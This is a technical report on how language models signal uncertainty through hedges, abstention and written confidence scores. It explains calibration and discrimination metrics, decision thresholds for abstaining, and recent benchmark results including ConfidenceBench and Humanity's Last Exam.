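# How language models express uncertainty: hedging words, abstention and numeric confidence scores compared

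## The three signals and how to score them

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Many people now put factual questions to assistants that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The answers are fluent whether or not they are right, so a reader who cannot check them has only the wording to go by. Researchers have therefore tried to get models to express uncertainty, and to find out whether that uncertainty is related to how likely the answers are to be right.

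Suppose someone asks a model what year the Forth Bridge, the railway bridge west of Edinburgh, opened. The answer is 1890, but the model is unsure. It can hedge ("It probably opened in 1890"), abstain ("I don't know when it opened") or give a numeric confidence score ("1890, confidence 70%"). The same model may produce any of these replies, depending on its training and what the prompt asks for, and each needs a different scoring method.

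### Hedges, abstentions and numbers

A hedge, which linguists also call an epistemic marker, is a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is, such as "probably", "might" or "I think". "I am certain" belongs in the same family, since a marker can raise the apparent confidence as well as lower it. Hedges are part of the answer, so the reader will see them anyway. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument for studying hedges, because people do not normally end a question by asking for a confidence figure.

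Abstention means declining to answer because the model does not know, or because the question does not give enough information for anyone to answer. The simplest form is "I don't know when it opened." A model also abstains when it points out that the question rests on a false premise, or that the user's pasted document never mentions the date.

A numeric confidence score is a number the model writes to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct, such as 80% or 4 out of 5. The model produces this number by continuing the text, as it does with any other output, rather than by reading an internal measurement.

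A policy refusal can look like an admission of ignorance. If someone asks for help with a weapon, a model may reply "I can't help with that" because the request is disallowed, which carries no information about what the model knows. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, which happens because answering would be unsafe, from epistemic abstention, which happens because the model cannot answer reliably. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, instead defines abstention as refusal to answer and includes refusals over potential harm. That definition suits a survey of when a system ought to hold back, but it causes problems when measuring knowledge, because a model that declines a tenth of medical questions on policy grounds will appear unsure about medicine.

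The border between abstaining and hedging is blurred too. Wen and colleagues use the term "partial abstention" for replies in which a model says it can't answer and then offers a tentative answer anyway. The grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on models that call a search engine, lists "I am not sure" and other expressions of "high uncertainty" as examples of abstention. An automatic grader following that prompt could count a heavily hedged but correct answer as an abstention. A workable test is whether the reply contains an answer that can be graded. By this test, "I'm not sure, but I think 1890" is a hedged answer, and "I'm not sure" on its own is an abstention.

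The papers also use these terms inconsistently. Tao and colleagues use "linguistic confidence" to mean hedges, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give both "I am 90% sure" and "I might be mistaken" as examples of linguistic uncertainty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, use "verbal confidence" for a written number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same term when the model picks one of ten labels running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt prints a probability band beside each label, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely", so the chosen phrase works as a ten-step number. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, use the clearest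 labels, dividing "verbalization" into numeric and linguistic kinds. For other papers, it helps to check the prompt before comparing figures, because what the model had to output determines which signal the researchers measured.

### Internal confidence

All three signals consist of words the model writes about its own answer. Researchers can also estimate a model's certainty without relying on those words, either from the probabilities it computes while writing or from how much its answers vary when they ask it the same question several times. This report calls such an estimate the model's internal confidence.

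The most direct method uses token probabilities. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, or token. The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so its probability is easy to read. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) takes the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the position where the letter goes and rescales them to add up to one. If A has a probability of 0.54 and the four letters together have 0.90, the model's confidence in A is 0.60.

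Token probabilities are harder to interpret for free-text answers because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The probability is spread over all the possible wordings, so a low figure for one may reflect uncertainty about the fact or only about how to phrase it. Many commercial services also do not reveal token probabilities.

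Sampling avoids both problems. The tester asks the same question many times, with the randomness of the model's word choice set high enough for the answers to differ, and checks how often they agree. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, draw twenty extra answers and define confidence as one minus the share that contradict the original. If eight of the twenty name a year other than 1890, the confidence in 1890 is 0.6. A second language model compares the answers, so that "1890" and "I think it was 1890" count as agreement. On a hundred cases, its scores correlated at 0.97 with those the researchers calculated by hand. The method requires twenty additional calls per question, plus the judging. Using fewer samples reduces the number of calls but makes the scale coarser. With five, confidence can only move in steps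 of 0.2.

Semantic entropy is a related method. As Wang and Zhang describe it, an auxiliary model groups the samples by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The score is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in each group. With natural logarithms, five samples that all mean the same thing score 0, and a three-to-two split scores 0.67. This score measures how scattered the model's answers to a question are, whereas a confidence score applies to one particular answer. Wang and Zhang use separate notation for the two and convert uncertainty scores to confidence scores before comparing methods.

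P(True) is the third common estimate and, unlike the other two, involves asking the model a question. Kadavath and colleagues show the model the original question with a proposed answer, then ask whether the proposed answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False". They use the probability the model assigns to (A), regardless of which option it would write. P(True) is therefore a self-assessment, like a written score, but it is read from the token probabilities. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

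These estimates can differ on the same answer, and none of them is the model's "real" confidence. A model that gives the same wrong year in all twenty samples has full internal confidence by the sampling method. Yona, Geva and Matias call such cases "honest mistakes".

### Two things to check a signal against

That last case shows that we can compare a signal with either the truth or the model's internal confidence, and that it can pass either check while failing the other.

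An uncertainty signal can be scored against the truth on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so 80% of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A signal can easily have one without the other. Yona, Geva and Matias imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help find the wrong answers. Conversely, a model that gives 99% to every correct answer and 98% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

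Calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones also respond to different treatments. Kadavath and colleagues found that adding more worked examples to the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration and did less for separation. Poor calibration is easier to fix from outside the model. Anyone with a set of graded answers can work out that the answers this model scores at 95% are right about 70% of the time and relabel them accordingly, but relabelling cannot separate two answers that have the same score.

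Faithfulness is the match between expressed confidence and internal confidence, and correctness does not enter into it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva turn it into a formula. For each claim in a reply they estimate its decisiveness, meaning the probability a reader would give the claim judging by the wording alone, and compare that with the model's confidence from repeated sampling:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

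Suppose the model answers "1890" without hedging, for a decisiveness of 1, but eight of its twenty resampled answers contradict it. Its internal confidence is 0.6, so the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If it had written "probably 1890", and readers had taken that as 0.7, the faithfulness would be 0.9. The score falls by the size of the gap whether the model hedges too much or too little, and it doesn't depend on the year the bridge opened.

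A plain average of this score is misleading when a model's internal confidence is mostly high. A model that never hedges and has an average internal confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9, though its wording conveys nothing about how its confidence varies. To compare models, the same 2024 paper therefore groups answers into ten bins by internal confidence and gives each bin equal weight, which lowers the never-hedging model's score to 0.5. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes 0.5 as the value for decisiveness "completely unrelated" to confidence, which is true for a model that never hedges but not in general. A model that hedged every answer to a decisiveness of 0.5 would have an average gap of only 0.25 and score 0.75, even though its hedges carry no information. Anyone using the metric should also look at the correlation between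 decisiveness and confidence.

Faithfulness also can't be measured for abstentions. A model that declines to answer makes no claim whose decisiveness or confidence one could compute, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva leave those questions out. The excluded questions made up 1% of the total under a standard prompt and 10% under a prompt that asked the model to hedge when uncertain, so the prompt changes which questions a faithfulness score covers.

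Comparing a signal with the truth helps a reader decide whether to act on an answer, while comparing it with the model's own state shows whether the model reports that state faithfully. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithfulness is the more attainable goal, since everything needed to achieve it is inside the model.

### The metrics and what each one misses

Five numbers do most of the work in this literature. Each of them can look good for a bad reason.

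Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A perfect ECE is zero. The constant score of 0.6 from the example above achieves this, so ECE does not measure discrimination. ECE also depends on the grouping, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a group. For example, a model might give twenty answers at 90% confidence, all correct, and twenty at 95%, of which seventeen are correct. In a single group, their average confidence and accuracy are both 92.5%, so the ECE is zero. If they are split by confidence score, each group is off by ten percentage points and the ECE is 0.10. Wang and Zhang use ten groups. Kadavath and colleagues also use ten but put the same number of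 predictions in each, which is awkward when a model writes "95%" most of the time, because identical scores have to go into different groups. Because the formula takes absolute values, ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and what happened:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

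A lower Brier score is better, and a constant 50% gets 0.25. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a wrong answer scores 0.90 at 95% confidence and 0.36 at 60%. The score is attractive because it reflects both calibration and discrimination, but a single figure doesn't show which of them is responsible for a poor result. It also depends on how hard the questions are, because a model that is nearly always wrong can get an excellent score by giving nearly every answer low confidence. Kadavath and colleagues noticed this on a programming test where their small models almost always failed.

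AUROC measures discrimination alone. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name inherited from radar.) It is easiest to understand through pairs. Match every correct answer with every wrong one, and count how often the correct answer has the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Since only the order counts, AUROC ignores calibration, and the model with its 99% and 98% scores a 1. AUROC also works for signals that are not numbers, provided they have an order. It doesn't show how many correct answers are lost when low-confidence answers are withheld at a particular threshold. In 2026 Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of its answers, has well-calibrated scores and reaches an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5%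 by withholding low-confidence answers would also discard 52% of the correct ones. Even at 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss is about 28%. They recommend plotting the whole curve of errors against correct answers lost, and not trusting either ECE or AUROC as a summary.

For abstention the basic pair is coverage and accuracy on answered questions:

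coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

accuracy on answered questions = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Coverage and accuracy mean little without each other. A model can get full coverage by answering everything, however many errors it makes, or perfect accuracy by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Even together, the two measures don't show whether the abstentions were sensible. Wen and colleagues list a measure called effective reliability that combines them. It is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the total number of questions. This formula assumes that one error cancels one correct answer, which is a judgement about how much errors matter. Making that judgement explicit leads to the rule for when a model ought to abstain.

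### When answering pays

Give one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and take away L points for an error. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If it answers, it gains one point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining gets zero. Answering is the better choice when the expression is above zero, which rearranges to

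p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. Wang and colleagues derive it this way, writing the penalty as λ. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead picks the threshold first and sets the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t), which is the same relation solved for the penalty. The threshold is 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3, and 0.9 when L = 9. With no penalty, as in most tests that report plain accuracy, the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

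If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores r points, the system should answer when its confidence is above (r + L)/(1 + L). A clinic that pays for a specialist each time its system abstains might set r at −0.2. With L = 1, the system should then answer when its confidence is above 0.4.

The rule is much older than language models. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, a paper on programs that may decline to classify an input, credits the cost-based version of the problem to Chow. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition systems and showed how the error rate follows from the rejection rate. The rule is optimal if the probabilities it uses are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no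 longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. This condition is a serious one for language models because the easiest probability to get is often a number the model wrote down itself.

Under the rule, an abstention indicates that the model's confidence is below t, and an answer indicates that it is not. Neither shows how far the confidence is from t, and both are hard to interpret if the model hasn't been given t. Two models may abstain at different rates because they differ in knowledge, or because they apply different thresholds to the same knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes to remove this ambiguity by stating the threshold in the instructions. It uses the term behavioral calibration for a model that then writes "I don't know" on exactly the questions where its chance of being correct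 is below the stated threshold, whatever that threshold is.

### Ten questions scored three ways

A small invented example shows how the three signals compare. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. In one run it may hedge, in another it writes a percentage after each answer, and in a third it may abstain. For simplicity, the underlying answers are the same in all three runs.

| Question | Answer when forced | Hedge | Written score | When free to abstain |
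|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | none | 95% | answers |
| 2 | right | none | 95% | answers |
| 3 | right | none | 95% | answers |
| 4 | wrong | none | 95% | answers |
| 5 | right | none | 95% | answers |
| 6 | right | "probably" | 95% | answers |
| 7 | wrong | "probably" | 95% | answers |
| 8 | right | "probably" | 90% | answers |
| 9 | wrong | "might" | 90% | abstains |
| 10 | wrong | "might" | 90% | abstains |

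The model gives seven answers at 95% confidence and gets five right, for an accuracy of 71% and a gap of 24 points. It gives three answers at 90% and gets one right, for an accuracy of 33% and a gap of 57 points. Weighting the gaps by 0.7 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.335. Grouping the two confidence levels together would not change the ECE here, because the model is overconfident at both and the gaps don't cancel. The Brier score is 0.345. Assigning 60% confidence to every answer would improve both scores, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but it would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

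The written scores do have some use for that. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and the three signals order them as follows:

| Signal | Pairs in the right order | Tied pairs | Pairs in the wrong order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 16 | 6 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Abstention | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Written scores | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0.67 |

The percentage scale has a hundred steps but ranks last. The model uses only two of them, and twelve pairs, half of the total, end in a tie. This crowding of scores into a few high values is called saturation. Abstention also has two levels and twelve ties, but its dividing line happens to fall in a better place. The hedges have three levels in use and fewer ties. Ten made-up questions can't show that hedges beat numbers in general, but they do show that a scale with more steps doesn't necessarily carry more information.

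If the model abstains on questions 9 and 10, coverage is 0.8 and accuracy on answered questions is six out of eight, or 0.75. With a penalty of L = 1, the model scores 6 − 2 = 4 points, compared with 6 − 4 = 2 for answering everything. With L = 3, it scores 6 − 6 = 0, compared with 6 − 12 = −6. A model breaks even when its accuracy on answered questions equals the threshold, which is 0.75 at L = 3.

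The model could have done better than break even by giving only its unhedged answers, which would earn 4 − 3 = 1 point. Those answers are right four times in five, above the 0.75 threshold, while the "probably" answers are right two times in three, below it. Someone who has the hedges can make this adjustment afterwards for any penalty, but the abstentions alone are not enough, because the model chose which questions to skip before the penalty was known and the abstentions don't show which of its remaining answers were less certain. The written scores are all above 0.75, so if taken at face value they would lead the model to answer everything and finish on −6. Correcting them first, to 71% and 33%, puts every question below the threshold, so the model abstains throughout and finishes on 0. The correction prevents the loss, but it cannot separate question 1 from question 4.

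The hedges in the table have an AUROC but no ECE. AUROC needs only an order, and few people would dispute that "might" is weaker than "probably". ECE needs a number for each word, and the result depends on the numbers chosen. If an unhedged answer counts as 100%, "probably" as 75% and "might" as 50%, the ECE is 0.225. If they count as 90%, 70% and 30%, the same answers give an ECE of 0.12. Readers therefore can't interpret an ECE for hedges unless they know which mapping produced it. Terranova and colleagues object to using single values at all because, they argue, people hear a hedge as a range.

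The column of forced answers also shows that the model was right to abstain on questions 9 and 10, since it would have got both wrong. Testers without forced answers need a convention for scoring abstentions. Tao and colleagues treat an abstention as a confidence of zero when they compute AUROC and leave it out when they compute ECE. This is reasonable, but it can make a model look much better than it is. Suppose the model had abstained on questions 1 and 2, which it knew, and answered the other eight. If the grader marks the abstentions as wrong answers with zero confidence, they look like well-caught errors and the AUROC is 0.67. If the grader uses the forced answers instead, the AUROC is 0.33, well below chance.

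## Asking for a numeric confidence score

Getting a numeric score takes only a sentence or two in the prompt, and it works on commercial models that hide their token probabilities. Those sentences involve several choices, though, and the scores depend on them. A prompt for the bridge question might read:

> What year did the Forth Bridge open? Think it through first. Then write your answer on one line and, on the next line, a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is correct. Use 100 only if you are certain, and 50 if you think the answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

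This version asks for reasoning first, then one answer and a percentage in the same reply. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, explains the numbers in a similar way and adds that 25 means a random guess among four options.

The tester also needs a rule for replies with no usable score. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat each one as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping them would unfairly favor models that decline the hard questions. But most of the refusals were to questions about the exact wording of well-known books, and most of those refusals gave copyright as the reason, so the rule treats some refusals made for policy reasons as uncertainty.

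### With the answer or in a second turn

Asking for a confidence score along with the answer might change the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, a study of 30 open models, by running the same questions with and without the request. Accuracy did not change. In base models, which have only learned to continue text, average token-probability confidence fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60 or 0.57 depending on the prompt. In instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, nothing they measured changed significantly.

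The alternative is to collect the answer first and ask for a confidence score in a separate query. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) repeats the question, presents the model's own full response as a proposed answer, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also tells the model not to give any reasoning or explanation. A separate query can score existing answers and cannot affect them, but it requires another call. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether looking back at a finished answer changes the score, so the reasons for preferring one timing are mostly practical.

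### The scale and the wording

Testers use scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, and there is little evidence that one of them is best. It seems clear, though, that testers shouldn't switch scales partway through. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence request, some with a different scale and some with "certainty" or "probability" in place of "confidence". Written scores rated 0.986 on the paper's measure of stability when the request stayed the same and 0.913 when it varied.

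A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to finer scales. They drew 16 answers per question from gpt-4.1-nano and chose among them by vote. A plain majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three labels, from "Uncertain" to "Very confident", raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. The advantage of scores over labels may not come from the extra steps alone, because the labels are also words rather than numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that small base models mostly gave scores of 8 or 10, so these models would gain little from extra steps.

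### Several candidates and several queries

There is much better evidence on whether to ask for one guess or several. In their June 2026 evaluation, Wang and Zhang compared three ways of asking Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini for a number. The figures below are averages over three sets of open-ended questions: trivia, questions that need several facts combined, and questions about a passage in a conversation.

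| What the model writes | AUROC, one query | ECE, one query | AUROC, five queries | ECE, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a score | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Two answers, each with a score | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| Several answers and "none of the above", with probabilities adding to 100% | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Accuracy was almost the same in every row, so the prompts changed the confidence scores much more than the answers. Wang and Zhang suggest that listing alternatives makes the model compare them, and that "none of the above" lets it assign the remaining probability. The effect was largest where overconfidence was worst. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, asking for the full distribution cut ECE from 0.64 to 0.20. On multiple-choice questions, the full distribution again had the lowest ECE, but asking for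 two scored answers gave a slightly higher AUROC.

A related approach is to ask for a separate score for each rival answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) does this for all four options of a multiple-choice question. Suppose a model gives 90% to 1890 and, when asked separately, 80% to 1889. The bridge can't have opened in both years, so the scores are too high whichever is right. DiNCo, one of the methods Wang and Zhang tested, divides the chosen answer's score by the sum of the scores for all the mutually incompatible answers. Leaving aside its adjustments for overlapping answers, this would give 1890 a score of 0.9 ÷ 1.7, or 53%. DiNCo then averages this score with the agreement among repeated samples. It reached an AUROC of 0.82.

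Repeating the query improves the results in every row of the table but requires five times as many queries. The gain comes partly from measuring agreement, since answers that disagree with the rest lower the combined score. The combined score still did better than semantic entropy, which measures only agreement across the same five samples and averaged an AUROC of 0.76. A single query for the full distribution reached 0.77, so it is the obvious method to try first on a small budget.

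Averaging can also make calibration worse. GPT-5-mini was right on about 95% of the conversational questions, and its single-query scores were almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01. Averaging five queries raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because a few stray answers lowered confidence that had been about right. In a test on Qwen3-4B, AUROC for written scores fluctuated as the number of samples grew, while methods that relied on agreement improved steadily.

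Wang and Zhang also tested SteerConf, which asks the same question under prompts that push the model towards more or less caution, then combines the average confidence score with how consistent the scores and answers were. Its average AUROC was 0.83, tied for the best in the table. But the most cautious prompt lowered GPT-5-mini's confidence scores so much that its ECE on the conversational questions reached 0.44, this time from underconfidence.

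### From the early findings to current models

Interest in written scores owes a lot to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), in which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that chat-tuned models could write scores that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. This was surprising because the probabilities come directly from the model's computation, while the score is only more text. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that the scores Tian's team got by simply asking were still overconfident. They also cite evidence that training on human feedback, the usual way of making a chat model, distorts token probabilities, so the scores may have been compared with a weak baseline.

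In 2024 Xiong, Hu and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts and found that the scores were often too high and clustered at round numbers near the top of the scale. More capable models tended to be better calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues compared written confidence scores with token probabilities using expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. In the instruction-tuned models they tested, the ECE was 0.287 for written scores and 0.286 for token probabilities, so asking for a score brought no advantage. In base models, token probabilities were clearly better, at 0.13 to 0.14 against 0.19 for written scores. These were open models answering without any reasoning, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage for written scores in stronger chat models.

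*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, clearly shows the improvement with capability. Its questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get an average Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser would. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, although it was among the newest. Within each generation, the larger model had the better score.

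### Written scores against token probabilities

Unlike most of this work, an August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues examined whether a model's written confidence score follows its own token probabilities. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, such as judging grammar or picking the funniest misspelling of a film title, and two tasks with free-text answers. Each model gave an answer and a score from 0 to 10. For the classification tasks, the researchers compared this score with the token probability of the chosen option.

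The average question-by-question correlation between the two measures was 0.135. At that level, differences in one measure account for less than 2% of the differences in the other. Averaging hides how weak this relationship is. When the researchers averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48, largely because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, it was about zero.

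| Average over tasks and models | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between written score and token probability | 0.172 | 0.118 |
| Distance between the two | 0.271 | 0.241 |
| ECE of the written score | 0.287 | 0.191 |

The difference in correlation is not quite significant at the 5% level, and the difference in distance is barely significant. The difference in ECE is far too large to be chance. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make the scores less reliable as probabilities without weakening their relationship to the model's internal confidence.

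That odd-looking combination makes sense given what each row measures. Suppose a model's token probabilities are 60%, 70% and 80% on three equally large groups of questions, and it gets exactly those shares right.

- If it writes 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation with the token probabilities is perfect, but every score is 20 points too high, so both the distance and the ECE are bad.
- If it writes 70% every time, the average distance is under 7 points and the ECE is zero. There is no correlation at all, because the score never changes.

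Scores and probabilities can also correlate for the wrong reason. This probably happened in the task with the misspelled titles, where correlation was high but accuracy was low. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both measures reflected how familiar the names looked.

The same logic explains their main statistical result, that the spread of the scores predicts these measures better than a model's family or version does. A wider spread went with a higher correlation, since a score has to vary to follow anything. It also went with a larger distance, since scores that vary more can be further off. For example, between Qwen versions 2.5 and 3, the standard deviation of the 14-billion-parameter base model's scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points on the ten-point scale, and the average correlation across the Qwen models fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

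On the free-text tasks, the researchers compared the scores with semantic entropy computed from five samples. For the instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia, but most were near zero on questions about a conversation. The example answers in the trivia prompts and the earlier answers in the conversations had random scores attached, which may have led the models to treat the numbers as arbitrary.

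#### What the prompt could and couldn't change

Base models need examples to show them the format, and the scores in those examples affect the results. Zhang and colleagues found that two example scores close together, such as 5 and 6, worked best. Identical example scores made the model repeat itself, and very high ones pushed the model's scores up to between 8 and 10.

Irrelevant remarks before the question also affected confidence scores in tests on three models. Praise for the model's earlier answers raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and halved the scores' correlation with token probabilities, from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism also raised the average, to 8.61, as did nonsense about talking to a toaster. Telling the model to make its score reflect its final-layer probabilities had no significant effect. The influence of irrelevant remarks is a practical problem for anyone who collects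 scores in a long conversation, where praise and complaints are common.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers, has become the most widely reported test of written confidence. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. This gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

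The first four rows below come from that paper. The other three are Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026, as listed in an encyclopedia entry titled *Humanity's Last Exam*.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
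| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |

A model that always wrote 95% would improve on this measure just by getting more questions right, so the falling errors don't by themselves show growing self-knowledge. Adding the two columns gives a rough ceiling on a model's average stated confidence. The ceiling is about 92% for GPT-4o, 91% for o1, 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the lower errors in that group may reflect only better answers. GPT-5's ceiling is 75%, so it did write lower scores on average.

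The newest figures vary even more. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, updated in September 2026, the most accurate entry answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39%. The next two are almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so it has to come from the confidence scores. Sonnet 5.5, in fourth place, has no calibration figure.

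Two features of the exam make models look worse. Contributors could only submit questions that several leading models had failed, which removed many of the questions on which those models' confidence would have been justified. This affects GPT-4o and other models of its time most. Some of the official answers are also wrong. The encyclopedia entry reports a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that answers such a question correctly with 95% confidence is counted as confidently wrong. Even so, the gap from *ConfidenceBench* is large. Claude Opus 4.6 had an ECE of 0.07 there, and a difference between the two formulas is unlikely to explain an increase from 7 points to 46. A model's calibration error on one set of questions doesn't carry over to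 another.

### Does reasoning first improve the score?

Yoon and colleagues argued in 2025 that models that reason before they answer also state better confidence scores. This is plausible, since a model that has tried two approaches and got two different results has evidence of its uncertainty in the text before it writes the score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies this setup, in which the model gives its score after both the reasoning and the answer.

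The cleanest later test is in *ConfidenceBench*, where ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but high effort brought no further improvement (0.121). Accuracy also rose from 74.9% to 76.6% between low and standard effort. If the model had given every answer the same calibrated confidence score, that rise alone would have lowered the Brier score by about 0.009, more than a third of the improvement. ECE was 0.078, 0.067 and 0.076 at low, standard and high effort, and these differences are smaller than the 0.027 by which it varied between runs at low effort. Any real gain beyond accuracy was probably in telling right answers from wrong ones.

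None of these settings turns reasoning off, so they can't show how much the first few steps of reasoning help. The large studies don't compare scores with and without reasoning either, because every method in Wang and Zhang's evaluation reasons first, and Zhang and colleagues told their models not to explain. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1, which reasons at length, had a lower calibration error than GPT-4o, but its extra correct answers alone would produce a difference of about that size. Reasoning first is still a sensible default because it often improves the answer, but there is little evidence that it makes the confidence score better calibrated.

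### Checking scores before using them

The first check is a histogram of the scores, which takes a minute and doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give scores near the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Clustering this heavy limits AUROC. Suppose a model scores 90 answers at 95% and ten lower, and 30 of the 100 answers are wrong. Even if all ten low scores fall on wrong answers, the AUROC is only 0.67, because the other 20 wrong answers tie with every right one. Zhang and colleagues advise against using scores for fine-grained decisions when the scores cluster at 9 and 10 out of 10.

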